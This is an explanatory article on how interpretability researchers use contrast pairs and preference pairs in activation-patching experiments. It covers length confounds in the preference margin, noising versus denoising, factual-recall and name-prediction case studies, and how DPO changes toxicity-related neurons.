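# Preference Pairs as Controlled Contrasts in Mechanistic Interpretability Experiments

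## Contrast pairs, activations and the preference margin

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Many of its experiments rely on contrast pairs, which are two inputs, two responses or two sets of internal values that an experimenter compares because they differ in some property. The simplest kind is a pair of prompts that differ in one word. Another kind is the preference pair, which is two responses to the same prompt, one labelled chosen (preferred) and the other rejected. Developers collect preference pairs in bulk to train language models, and interpretability researchers now reuse them in experiments.

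### Why two runs and not one

A language model given the words "The key" should rate "is" as a more likely continuation than "are". Suppose an experimenter wants to find the parts of the network that determine this preference. A single run produces a very large set of internal numbers, called activations, and nothing marks which ones relate to singular and plural. Most relate to something else, such as the text being in English, the noun naming an object, or the possibility that a verb comes next.

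One option is ablation, which means switching off parts of the model, often by setting their activations to zero, and checking whether the model loses its preference for "is". But ablation finds any part the model needs for the sentence, whatever that part does. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), a survey of causal methods in interpretability, gives the example of a neuron that detects the word "dog". Ablating it may hurt the model's choice of verb, even though the neuron has no general role in agreement. Zero is also an arbitrary value that may be far from a neuron's usual activation, so ablation can push the network into an off-distribution state, unlike those it produces on ordinary text.

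A second prompt largely gets round this. Mueller and colleagues pair "The key" with "The keys", for which the right verb is "are". The experimenter runs the model on both, takes the activation of one part from the "keys" run, and puts it into the "key" run in place of the original. If the model now leans towards "are", that part carries information about the number of the noun. In symbols, the part's indirect effect is

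$$\mathrm{IE} = m(x \mid z = z_1) - m(x \mid \mathrm{do}(z = z_2))$$

where $x$ is the prompt "The key", $z_1$ is the part's own activation on that prompt, $z_2$ is its activation on "The keys", and $m$ is a score, here the probability of "is" minus the probability of "are". The "do" means that the experimenter sets the value by hand. That intervention is what makes the result evidence about causes, which a mere correlation between an activation and the verb would not be.

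If the swap changes nothing, the part may be irrelevant, or it may do the same thing for both prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Swapping between those prompts finds the parts that distinguish Merkel from Biden, but misses the parts that determine that the answer is a country, because they do the same thing for both prompts.

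The choice of the paired prompt therefore determines what the experiment tests. The same guide gives the example of "The Colosseum is in", which the model should complete with "Rome". If the paired prompt is "The Louvre is in", the swap traces how the model processes the landmark. Using an Italian version of the original sentence traces the language instead, and may not reveal the components that recall the fact.

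### The parts of a transformer

The language models in these experiments are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each token position has one running vector, called the residual stream, and each layer adds its output to that vector through two kinds of block. An attention block contains several attention heads, each of which moves information from earlier positions to the current one. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block transforms the information at each position separately. A component is any part that an experimenter can change by itself, such as one head or one MLP block.

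After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. Because the residual stream is a sum, the gap between two logits is also a sum (up to a normalisation step), with a term from each component. This is one reason Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit gap more than other scores. Probabilities are a worse measure because a component that adds 2 to a logit can raise the token's probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on the starting probability.

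Activation patching means copying activations from one run of a model into another. The experimenter runs the model on one of two similar prompts and saves its activations. They then run it on the other prompt, overwrite one component's activation with the saved value, and measure how much the output changes. They repeat this patched run for each component. Usually one prompt produces the behaviour under study (the clean run) and the other does not (the corrupted run). Copying activations from the clean run into the corrupted run (denoising) tests something different from copying them the other way (noising).

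A patch can replace the whole residual stream at one layer and position, which carries over everything that earlier layers added there, or only a single neuron's activation, which is one number. In both cases the later layers recompute their outputs, so the measured effect includes how they process the new value.

### Preference pairs and what they train

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual way of collecting preference pairs. Developers take a model already fine-tuned on good examples, sample two responses to each prompt, and ask human labellers which they prefer. The label is relative, so both responses may be correct or both wrong, as Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Labellers often rate their preference on a scale of five or eight steps, but developers commonly reduce the ratings to "chosen"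 and "rejected", so a slight preference looks the same as a strong one in the data.

Labels also come from other language models, which Lambert reports now label most of the popular datasets for methods such as DPO (below). A human label costs a dollar or more, while a model's label costs less than a cent. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but not very biased, while a model's labels are consistent but systematically biased, for instance towards longer answers or answers that resemble its own.

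Some preference pairs can be labeled without a judge. In mathematics, a program can mark a correct answer as chosen and an incorrect one as rejected. For the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, the developers took the chosen responses from a large model, Qwen 3 32B, and the rejected ones from a small model in the same family, Qwen 3 0.6B. An experimenter who reuses those pairs is comparing a large model's prose with a small model's, so the contrast includes every difference between the two models' writing habits.

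One use of the pairs is to train a reward model. This is a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, the reward $r(x, y)$, for a prompt $x$ and a response $y$. Training assumes the Bradley–Terry model of choice, in which the probability that a judge prefers the chosen response $y_c$ to the rejected response $y_r$ depends only on the gap between their rewards:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

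The training loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, so it falls as the reward differential (the chosen response's reward minus the rejected one's) grows. A reward means little by itself, since adding 10 to every response's reward changes none of the predicted choices. Developers then use reinforcement learning to train a language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly.

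Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, does without the separate reward model and works on the language model's own probabilities. The quantity to know is the preference margin, the log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one:

$$M = \log p(y_c \mid x) - \log p(y_r \mid x)$$

Write $M_{\text{ref}}$ for the same margin under a frozen reference model, normally a copy of the model from before DPO. With the terms rearranged, the DPO loss for one pair is

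$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(M - M_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

where $\beta$ controls how far the model may drift from the reference. Training therefore widens the margin relative to where it started. Nothing in the loss requires the chosen response to become more probable. In fact, Lambert notes, both responses often become less probable under DPO, and the rejected one simply falls further. Anyone who reports a larger margin should look at the two log-probabilities separately before concluding that the model has moved towards the chosen response. (The word "margin" also has another use. The developers of Llama 2 applied it to the gap between labellers' ratings of the two responses, which is a fact about the labellers and not about the model.)

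### Three jobs for a pair

*Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) compares neuron activations on chosen and rejected responses in reward models trained for helpfulness, harmlessness or both. The root-mean-square differences lie between 0.0023 and 0.0082, and the paper concludes that mostly the same neurons process both responses. This kind of average can hide large differences in individual neurons. If one neuron in 10,000 differs by 0.26 and the rest agree, the result is 0.0026. Still, experimenters have to look for differences within shared components, and they can use a preference pair in that search in three ways.

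A preference pair can supply the two runs. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, swaps a component's activations between the preferred and the dispreferred response and measures the change in reward. The experiment has the same design as the one with "The key" and "The keys", but uses responses in place of prompts. Any difference between the responses may change the reward, because it may be present in the swapped activations.

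A preference pair can instead be used to measure an intervention's effect. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) compares a base model with a version tuned on preferences. Both models process the same text, the experimenter copies one layer's activations from one model into the other, and the change in the preference margin measures the effect. The contrast is between the two models rather than the two responses, so a large difference in response length doesn't weaken the intervention, though it may distort the measurement.

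Finally, the two responses can supply two sets of activations whose difference becomes a direction. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) takes the residual stream at the final token of each response and subtracts the rejected vector from the chosen one, separately at each layer, then trains a linear classifier on the results. Averaging such differences over $n$ pairs gives the mean-difference direction,

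$$d = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big( h(x_i, y_{c,i}) - h(x_i, y_{r,i}) \big)$$

where $h$ is the activation at some fixed layer and position. Adding $d$ to a model's activations while it runs, in order to change its behaviour, is called steering. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) does a similar subtraction on features, the patterns that tools such as sparse autoencoders extract from activations, by comparing how often each feature fires on the two responses.

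Averaging cancels accidental differences between responses and keeps the systematic ones, including those nobody intended. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026), the activations from chosen and rejected responses mostly overlap, but their centres are clearly separated. When the researchers shuffled the labels, the centres merged. They take this as confirmation of genuine preference structure. The test does rule out an artefact of the plotting method, but it doesn't show that the gap reflects quality, because shuffling would also erase a gap that arose only because the chosen responses were longer.

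### How length enters the margin

A model's log-probability for a response is a sum over its tokens:

$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_{t} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

A response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, none of which can be above zero, so each added token can lower the total but never raise it. For example, a chosen response with 20 tokens might have a log-probability of −42, and a rejected one with 30 tokens might have −45.

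| | Tokens | Log-probability | Average per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 20 | −42 | −2.1 |
| Rejected | 30 | −45 | −1.5 |
| Chosen minus rejected | | +3 | −0.6 |

The margin is +3, so the model gives the chosen response, as a complete string, about twenty times the probability of the rejected one ($e^3 \approx 20$). Yet the per-token averages favour the rejected response, whose tokens have a typical (geometric mean) probability of about 0.22, against 0.12 for the chosen response. The results differ because the sum measures how likely the model is to produce the whole response, while the average measures how well it predicts the text token by token. If the rejected response had stopped at 20 tokens with the same average, its log-probability would have been −30 and the margin −12.

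*REFA* (2024), a paper on preference training, describes how summed log-probabilities can favor shorter responses. If the tokens of two responses all have a log-probability of around $-c$, a response of $|y|$ tokens scores about $-c|y|$, so the shorter one scores higher without being any better. The same problem arises in multiple-choice tests, where summed scores may frequently pick the shortest answer, according to *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024). That paper's remedies include dividing the score by the number of tokens or bytes, or subtracting the log-probability that the answer would have without the question.

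Length still affects the result when an experimenter looks only at changes in the margin, as in patching. Suppose a patch does slight general damage and lowers the log-probability of every token in both responses by 0.1. The chosen response falls to −44 and the rejected one, which is longer, falls to −48, so the margin rises from 3 to 4. The patch appears to have strengthened the preference, but it only made the model slightly worse at predicting text. The gap between the per-token averages stays at −0.6. Heimersheim and Nanda warn of a related false positive with the logit gap, which can grow because a patch has lowered the wrong answer's logit.

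Averaging would have caught that case, and *Recompute or Reuse?* (2026) scores its candidate answers by mean log-probability to reduce the advantage of short ones. SimPO, a variant of DPO, also averages. But in the reasoning data of *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026), the average log-probability rises with response length. Responses from one source model, which writes longer reasoning steps, also score well above those from all the others. Dividing by length can thus replace a bias towards short responses with a bias towards long ones. It is safer to report both the summed and averaged figures, and to be wary of any result that holds for only one of them.

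### The matching assumption

However a pair is used, researchers usually interpret the result by assuming that its two sides differ only in the property of interest. Any other difference that could explain the result is a confound. With "The key" and "The keys", a reader can check the assumption by eye, and the two prompts line up word by word. A response of 20 tokens and one of 30 do not line up, and the label "chosen" does not separate their differences in accuracy, tone, length, layout and perhaps which model wrote them.

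Lambert lists several unintended biases in preference labels, including preferences for long answers, certain formatting, agreement with the user, and a good opening. Collecting more data does not remove these biases. If the chosen response is the longer one in most pairs, ten times as many pairs will give a more precise estimate of the same mixture of length and quality.

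## Clean and corrupted prompts: factual recall and name prediction

The easiest contrast pairs to interpret are the ones that experimenters write themselves. Both prompts are short, they differ in a word or two, and the behaviour under study is the next token. Much of the practical advice about patching comes from two tasks of this kind, in which the model either recalls a fact or predicts which of two names comes next.

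### Three runs

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the standard procedure using two prompts about landmarks. The clean prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model should complete with "Paris". The corrupted prompt is "The Colosseum is in", which it should complete with "Rome".

Patching this pair takes three runs. The clean run provides the activations to save. The corrupted run, on the Colosseum prompt, gives the starting logits of "Paris" and "Rome". The patched run repeats the corrupted run with one component's activation copied from the clean run.

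The score is the logit difference, $\mathrm{LD} = \text{logit}(\text{Paris}) - \text{logit}(\text{Rome})$, rescaled by the gap between the two unpatched runs:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Suppose the logits come out like this:

| Run | "Paris" | "Rome" | LD |
|---|---|---|---|
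| Clean | 15 | 11 | 4 |
| Corrupted | 10 | 13 | −3 |
| Patched | 12 | 11.5 | 0.5 |

The effect is $(0.5 + 3)/(4 + 3) = 0.5$, so this one component recovers half of the gap. A score of 0 means the patch left the logit difference unchanged, and 1 means it fully restored the clean difference. Scores can fall below 0 or rise above 1. If a component raises the logits of all city names by 2, the difference stays the same and the component scores 0, which is correct because it does not distinguish the Eiffel Tower from the Colosseum.

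The division puts different pairs on one scale, but the result is unreliable when the model hardly separates the two prompts. If the logit difference is 0.2 in the clean run and −0.2 in the corrupted run, a stray change of 0.2 counts as half of the full effect.

### Noising and denoising

The patched run above is an example of denoising. Noising, which here involves no random noise, goes in the other direction and measures how much of the clean result is lost. If noising the same component lowers the clean logit difference from 4 to 3.3, the loss is 0.7 out of 7, or 0.1, even though denoising it recovered 0.5.

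These numbers are compatible. Heimersheim and Nanda describe denoising as a test of whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising as a test of whether it is necessary to maintain it. They illustrate the difference with a circuit in which components A and B feed C, and only C affects the output. If C produces the clean behaviour only when A and B both carry their clean values, denoising A alone does nothing, because B is still corrupted, but noising A alone breaks the behaviour. If C requires only one clean input, denoising A alone restores the behaviour, and noising A alone does nothing, because B is still clean.

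| Patch | Both needed (A AND B) | Either enough (A OR B) |
|---|---|---|
| Denoise A | No change | Behaviour restored |
| Noise A | Behaviour lost | No change |
| Denoise C | Behaviour restored | Behaviour restored |
| Noise C | Behaviour lost | Behaviour lost |

Denoising alone misses A and B in the AND circuit, and noising alone misses them in the OR circuit. C passes every test but is only part of the mechanism. Its saved activation comes from a run in which A and B were clean, so it already includes their effects. A late component that looks sufficient may just be combining the outputs of earlier ones.

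The choice of corrupted prompt can also change which components an experiment identifies, even when the circuit is the same. In another of Heimersheim and Nanda's toy examples, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron that receives both words raises the logit of "Prize". If the corrupted prompt is two random words, noising identifies the head, the neuron and both input words, while denoising identifies only the neuron. But if the corrupted prompt keeps "Peace" and replaces only "Nobel", denoising the head is enough to restore the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow changes like this for exploration, and broader changes that vary everything relevant when checking a finished hypothesis.

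Which prompt counts as "clean" is also partly a choice, since the Colosseum prompt is a valid sentence with its own right answer. If A and B must both carry their Eiffel Tower values for the model to answer "Paris", then a Colosseum value in either one is enough for "Rome", so the same circuit is an AND for "Paris" and an OR for "Rome". Whether a component is necessary or sufficient therefore depends on the answer and the alternative being compared.

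OR circuits occur in real models. When researchers ablate certain heads in the name-prediction task, backup heads partly replace them. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which the backup heads compensated for about 70% of the loss. At that rate, noising a component that contributes 10 to the logit difference would lower the difference by only 3.

### Random noise or another landmark

Writing a matched partner for every prompt takes effort. In 2022, Meng and colleagues avoided this work with a method called causal tracing. They corrupted each prompt by adding random Gaussian noise to the embeddings of its subject (the input vectors that represent "The Eiffel Tower", for example), then denoised as usual. Their results suggested that models recall facts in MLP blocks in the early-middle layers, at the last token of the subject.

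Zhang and Nanda tested how far that finding depends on the noise. They ran GPT-2 XL, an older open model, on 145 pairs of factual prompts from the original dataset, using two kinds of corruption. The first added noise with three times the standard deviation of the embeddings. The second, token replacement, swapped the subject for a similar one with the same number of tokens. In each patched run, they restored five neighbouring MLP blocks at the last subject token.

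The effect had a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was barely noticeable with token replacement. Zhang and Nanda also varied the number of blocks they restored together, and the peak was two to five times higher with noise than with replacement.

They do not conclude that the original finding was an illusion, and in some arithmetic tasks with another model, GPT-J, token replacement gave the sharper peak. GPT-2 XL also gets only 49% of the 145-pair dataset right, so it is a rough tool for studying recall. Still, a peak that shrinks so much under a reasonable alternative method is weak evidence that recall happens in one narrow band of layers.

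Under noise, restoring five blocks together gave a peak 1.75 times as high as summing their separate effects, perhaps because the blocks work jointly, as in the AND circuit. The results also depended on the score. With token replacement, the total effect at the last subject token was 4.33 times that at the middle subject tokens when Zhang and Nanda measured probability, but only 1.22 times when they measured logit difference. With noise and logit difference, the ratio was 0.77, so the middle tokens had the larger effect.

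### Finding the heads that predict a name

The name-prediction task is indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", the model should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues had already worked out much of how GPT-2 small does this with several classes of attention heads. Duplicate-token heads detect that "John" appears twice, with help from induction heads, which respond to repeated patterns. S-inhibition (subject-inhibition) heads then steer the model away from "John". Name movers attend to "Mary" from the last position and copy it to the output, while negative name movers make "Mary" less likely.

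That gave Zhang and Nanda a known circuit to look for. Over 500 prompts, they corrupted the second "John", either by adding noise or by replacing it with "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer. They then restored one head at a time, and counted a head as detected if its effect was two standard deviations away from the average. With the probability of the original answer as the score, they detected these heads:

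| Class of head | Token replacement | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Duplicate-token heads | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| S-inhibition heads | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Negative name movers | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Induction heads | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

All of these heads belong to the known circuit, but both methods missed most of the name movers, which copy the answer to the output. The results were closer when scored by logit difference, with both methods finding equal numbers of name movers, S-inhibition heads, negative name movers and induction heads, but still not the same set of heads overall.

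Token replacement missed one negative name mover because it leaves the model's probability for "Mary" at only 0.03, so no patch can lower it by more than 0.03. A head had to lower the probability by about 0.027 to count as detected, and this one lowered it by 0.022. Noise leaves the probability at 0.13, so a harmful head can cause a larger drop. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all three names with unrelated ones, the probability fell to 0.0005, and they could detect neither negative head using probability, though they could still detect both using the logit difference.

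The choice of which words to corrupt mattered at least as much. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the first "John" and "Mary" instead of the second "John", almost every combination of method and score found all three name movers. Changing the second "John" switches which name is the answer, whereas changing the other two names changes what the name movers copy.

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's mechanism as well as removing information. On clean prompts, the name movers give "Mary" 0.58 of their attention on average. Token replacement keeps this pattern but reverses the names. Under noise, the heads give 0.26 to "Mary" and 0.21 to the first "John". This split is not strong evidence of disruption by itself, because a model without information about which name repeats would have no basis for favouring either.

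A second, more convincing test restored the S-inhibition heads. The name movers depend largely on these heads, so restoring them should repair the behaviour. The normalised logit difference reached 1.04 under token replacement but only 0.49 under noise, where the name movers' attention also did not return to normal. One early duplicate-token head, which reads the noisy embeddings almost directly, appeared to be harmful under noise, although it helps with the task on clean prompts.

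Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend token replacement wherever a matched prompt exists, and noise only as a fallback. They call their evidence for disruption tentative. Their largest model had 6 billion parameters, and they tested only denoising. Heimersheim and Nanda also note that slightly weaker noise may not corrupt the run at all, since the model can still recover the right answer.

### Fixed counterfactuals in MIB

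If the corrupted prompt has this much influence, researchers can compare methods fairly only by using the same corrupted prompts for each. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, supplies a fixed set, which it calls counterfactual inputs. Its four main tasks are IOI, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. The models range from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B.

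Each IOI sentence comes with eight counterfactuals. Applied to the sentence about John and Mary, the four basic ones look like this, and the other four are combinations of the last three changes:

| Names, in order | Right answer | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| John, Mary, John | Mary | (original) |
| John, Mary, Bob | None | No name repeats |
| Mary, John, John | Mary | The order of the first two names |
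| John, Mary, Mary | John | Which name repeats, and so the answer |
| Alice, Bob, Alice | Bob | The names, but not the pattern |

One part of the benchmark tests methods for finding circuits. A method selects some of the connections between components, and the evaluators replace all the others with activations from the counterfactual input (for IOI, the version with no repeated name). They then calculate how much of the model's behaviour survives:

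$$f = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{whole model}) - m(\text{nothing})}$$

Here $m$ is a logit difference and "nothing" is the model with every connection replaced. This applies the rescaling from the Eiffel Tower example to a whole circuit. Mueller and colleagues average the distance between $f$ and 1 over circuits of many sizes, so 0 is the best score. Random circuits score around 0.7.

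Matched prompts did well on this test, where lower scores are better. For IOI in GPT-2 small, a fast approximation to patching scored 0.03 when it used counterfactual inputs to find the circuit, 0.29 when it used average activations, and 0.30 when it used replacement values trained to do as little damage as possible.

But Mueller and colleagues expected this, because the evaluation itself uses counterfactual inputs. They also tested a model that they had trained to contain a known IOI circuit, so they could check whether a method found the right connections. On that test, the same approximation scored 0.73 out of 1 with counterfactual inputs, 0.78 with averages and 0.77 with the trained values. This is only one small artificial model, and the best score on it (0.81) came from a different method that does use counterfactual inputs. Still, the large advantage in the main results partly reflects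 how the benchmark scores methods.

Exact patching of one connection at a time was not reliably the best method either. It scored 0.02 for IOI in GPT-2 small but 0.49 in Qwen 2.5. This may be because Mueller and colleagues had to run it on fewer examples. It may also be because, as with the AND and OR circuits, testing parts one at a time does not predict what happens when several change together.

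The other part of the benchmark tests methods for finding where a model stores a particular piece of information. In one example, the original prompt is a multiple-choice question with options labelled A, B, C and D, and the fourth option is correct. The counterfactual labels the options E, Z, F and L, and the second option is correct. If the features swapped in from the counterfactual encode the answer's position, the patched model should output "B". If they encode the answer's letter, it should output "Z". Changing only the position would not distinguish the two possibilities, because the model should output "B" in either case.

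The best method was distributed alignment search, which learns directions in the activations by training on such swaps. For answer position in Gemma 2, averaged over layers, its swaps produced the predicted output 77% of the time, compared with 63% for selected individual neurons and 51% for selected features from a sparse autoencoder. Distributed alignment search had an advantage because only it learned its features from the hypothesis under test. The comparison between neurons and autoencoder features was even in this respect, and across the benchmark the autoencoder features did no better than the neurons.

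### From facts to a preference

A factual recall prompt has a correct answer, such as "Paris" rather than "Rome", but a preference often has none. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) uses constructed prompts to study how a model chooses between short-term and long-term options. The model is Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open model that does not write out reasoning before it answers, so its choice always appears at a predictable position.

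Their first set of prompts offers two options labelled (A) and (B), such as products that a company can ship this quarter and technologies that will matter in 20 years. Half of the 1,000 examples contain time words, and the other half only imply the contrast. The researchers make the corrupted version by swapping the two labels and leaving the text of the options in place. Expressing the same preference then requires the other letter, but the prompt's wording and length stay the same.

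A model might choose an option because it comes first or is labelled A, so the researchers ran every question with the options in both orders and repeated everything under seven labelling schemes, including numbers, number words and a pair of symbols. They also had two language models rate the examples for differences in vocabulary, length, tone and other features, and revised or dropped the poor ones.

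A separate test justified the concern about order. The researchers gave the model deadlines that only the short-term investment could meet, but it chose the long-term investment 47–53% of the time because of the order of the options rather than uncertainty about time. The researchers controlled for order and labels in the (A)/(B) prompts, where they used a gradient-based approximation to patching. They did the actual patching on two other sets.

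#### Aligning prompts of different lengths

One of those sets asks the model to choose, for example, between $20,000 in 6 months and $500,000 in 10 years, often with a stated time horizon such as 8 months. Different horizons and amounts can take up different numbers of tokens, so the same position in two prompts may hold different words. To line them up, the researchers use the headings and other fixed markers in the template as anchors, and interpolate between them. A position $p$ between anchors $a$ and $b$ in one prompt corresponds to

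$$p' = a' + \frac{p - a}{b - a}\,(b' - a')$$

in the other, where $a'$ and $b'$ are the matching anchors. If the anchors are at 80 and 90 in one prompt and at 80 and 95 in the other, position 84 maps to position 86. The match is exact at the anchors and approximate in between.

It breaks down when one prompt contains something that the other lacks. In one pair, the clean prompt has a 24-token sentence setting an 8-month deadline, and the corrupted prompt has no such sentence. The mapping pairs the deadline with part of an unrelated instruction. Noising those positions does change the model's choice, but the patch removes the deadline and inserts the wrong text at the same time. (Whole responses of different lengths make this problem much worse.)

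From 4,588 prompts, the researchers obtained 71 pairs with a valid alignment and a large enough logit difference. Noising the attention block in layer 24 had the largest effect, removing about 0.56 of the normalised logit difference. No other single attention or MLP block exceeded 0.5. The next largest effects came from noising attention in layer 21 and the MLP blocks in layers 31 and 35.

For the top attention blocks, noising had a much larger effect than denoising. This suggests that the model needs several blocks at once, as in an AND circuit. Rios-Sialer and colleagues instead interpret the result as redundancy, meaning that the model stores the same information in several places. But redundant blocks would act like an OR circuit, where noising one block would have little effect because the others would make up for it.

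#### Prompts with exactly 34 tokens

The other patched set has no alignment problem, because every prompt has 34 tokens and the goal always takes up the same seven positions. Each prompt names a goal and asks whether it is short-term or long-term. For instance, "cook a warm dinner for the family" is paired with "become a top chef in the city". Words such as "daily" and "years" are banned. Half of the pairs mention "short-term" first and half mention "long-term" first.

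Because of this, the researchers could follow the effect through the prompt position by position. Patching mattered at the words of the goal in the early layers, at the words "short-term or long-term" in the middle layers, and at the final token in the later layers. At the final token, patching the residual stream had no detectable effect on the logit difference before layer 20. By layer 27, it recovered 84% of the difference when "short" was the clean answer and 80% when "long" was.

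Layer 24 again had the strongest attention block, and the gradient-based method had also identified that layer on the (A)/(B) prompts. This agreement across three kinds of prompt is the best evidence in the study, because the prompts don't all share any single quirk of wording. The MLP results agree less well. Patching all positions together in the 34-token prompts pointed to MLP blocks in layers 8–11, which did not stand out on the investment prompts.

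Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tried to change the preference by steering with a direction taken from the (A)/(B) examples. Steering at layer 22 raised the average log-probability per token of long-term answers by 1.22 relative to short-term ones. They describe this as 3.4 times higher odds, but the score is an average over tokens, so 3.4 is a factor per token, not the change in odds for a whole answer.

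#### What careful construction costs

With prompts this controlled, the experimenter knows which words changed and can patch each position into its exact counterpart. But changing those words may change more than the time horizon. Becoming a top chef takes longer than cooking dinner, but it is also more prestigious. Goals about careers or mastery make up 46% of the 160 pairs, so some of the components could be responding to words about achievement. The investment prompts contain no such words and still point to layer 24, which counts against that explanation. However, all three sets of prompts end in a forced choice between two answers, so layer 24 may be involved in making the choice rather than in representing time. Rios-Sialer and colleagues do not resolve this. They suggest patching between two short-term goals as a control, which should have little effect if the components carry only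 the time horizon, but they have not run it.

The templates are also narrow. The 34-token prompts all use one sentence frame, and the investment prompts all concern money. Every patching result described here comes from one model. The researchers dropped 40 of the original 200 goal pairs because the model classified them wrongly, so the results cover only pairs it classified correctly.

Finally, the behaviour has to be visible in one token, because a logit difference compares two rival tokens at a single position, such as "Paris" and "Rome" or "short" and "long". The investment prompts also include an instruction to explain the choice, but the main patching score does not measure the explanation. In ordinary preference data, the explanation may be what makes one response better, and the difference can span hundreds of tokens.

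## Preference pairs as a test of changes made by tuning

Ordinary preference pairs are hard to patch because the two responses rarely line up token by token. Experimenters can avoid this problem by running a base model and its tuned version on the same text and copying activations from one model into the other. They then use the preference pair only to score the result.

Such experiments aim to find where tuning made a difference in the network. Researchers had asked this question about DPO before anyone used the preference margin to answer it.

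### DPO and toxicity

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 medium with DPO to write less abusive text, then compared the model before and after. They built 24,576 preference pairs from Wikipedia sentences. For each sentence, GPT-2 wrote an ordinary continuation as the chosen response. It wrote the rejected response while a toxicity classifier pushed its activations towards abuse. Because one model wrote both responses, they differ in fewer ways than the responses in most preference data.

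On 1,199 prompts that tend to provoke abuse, DPO lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208. Yet the weights barely changed, with every parameter keeping a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its old value. To see how such small changes could reduce toxicity, Lee and colleagues looked at individual MLP neurons. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by how strongly the neuron activates. Some of these vectors promote swear words and insults. DPO left those vectors almost unchanged, but their neurons activated less, because small changes across many earlier layers added up to an offset that moved the residual stream away from the states that trigger them.

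The abusive behaviour was therefore easy to bring back. Multiplying the input weights of only seven toxic neurons by ten returned the tuned model's toxicity to 0.458. (A similar trick in Llama 2 7B worked only partly, raising toxicity from 0.138 to 0.244 at most, against 0.359 before DPO.)

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) found in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* that suppressing the most toxic neurons accounts for little of DPO's effect. They set the 256 most toxic neurons in the pretrained model to their average activations after DPO and left everything else unchanged. This reproduced 24% of the improvement in GPT-2 medium, 17% in Mistral 7B, 3% in Llama 3.1 8B and 2.5% in Gemma 2 2B. Amplifying a few of these neurons can still restore the toxic output.

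Yang and colleagues found that 52–58% of all MLP neurons shifted to reduce the toxic direction in the residual stream, while the rest increased it. Patching all the neurons in the first set lowered toxicity further than DPO did in two models, and nearly as far in the other two. The comparison is unfair to DPO because the patch copies only the helpful shifts. The result still supports a distributed account rather than a localised one, since the explanation needs more than half of the neurons.

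### Chaudhury's swaps between two models

In *Alignment is Localized*, Archie Chaudhury concluded nearly the opposite, that tuning for human preferences acts through a narrow band of middle layers. The experiment used the base model Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version, which share a tokenizer and 16-layer architecture, and 80 human-labelled pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data.

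Chaudhury replaced the hidden states of one layer in the base model with those of the tuned model. The effect of a swap at layer $\ell$ is

$$E_\ell = M_{\text{patched at } \ell} - M_{\text{base}}$$

where $M$ is the preference margin. A positive effect means that the tuned activations moved the base model towards the human labels.

Differences between the two responses do not affect the intervention, but they do enter the score. If the chosen responses in these 80 pairs are more polite, a layer that makes polite text more probable will look like a layer for alignment. (The margin also depends on the lengths of the responses, so general damage can change it.)

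Chaudhury reports that swapping tuned activations into the base model raised the margin most in the middle layers and little in the early and late ones. Swaps from the base model into the tuned one had little effect at any depth. Several further tests appear to support the same conclusion, but there is a problem with the layer pattern.

### What a swap at the last layer should give

The residual stream is a running total, so swapping the whole stream at layer 8 would carry over a change that tuning had made only in layer 2. A large effect at one layer shows that the difference is present by that layer, but it may have arisen in a much earlier one.

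The same reasoning gives a prediction for the last layer. After that point, the base model has nothing left to do except a final normalisation and the conversion to logits. The patched model should therefore assign almost the same probabilities as the tuned model:

$$E_{\text{last}} \approx M_{\text{tuned}} - M_{\text{base}}$$

If the base model's margin is 2 and the tuned model's is 10, the last swap should raise the base model's margin by about 8, and the reverse swap should lower the tuned model's by about the same amount. The effect may rise unevenly or overshoot in earlier layers, but at the last layer it has to equal the full difference between the models' margins.

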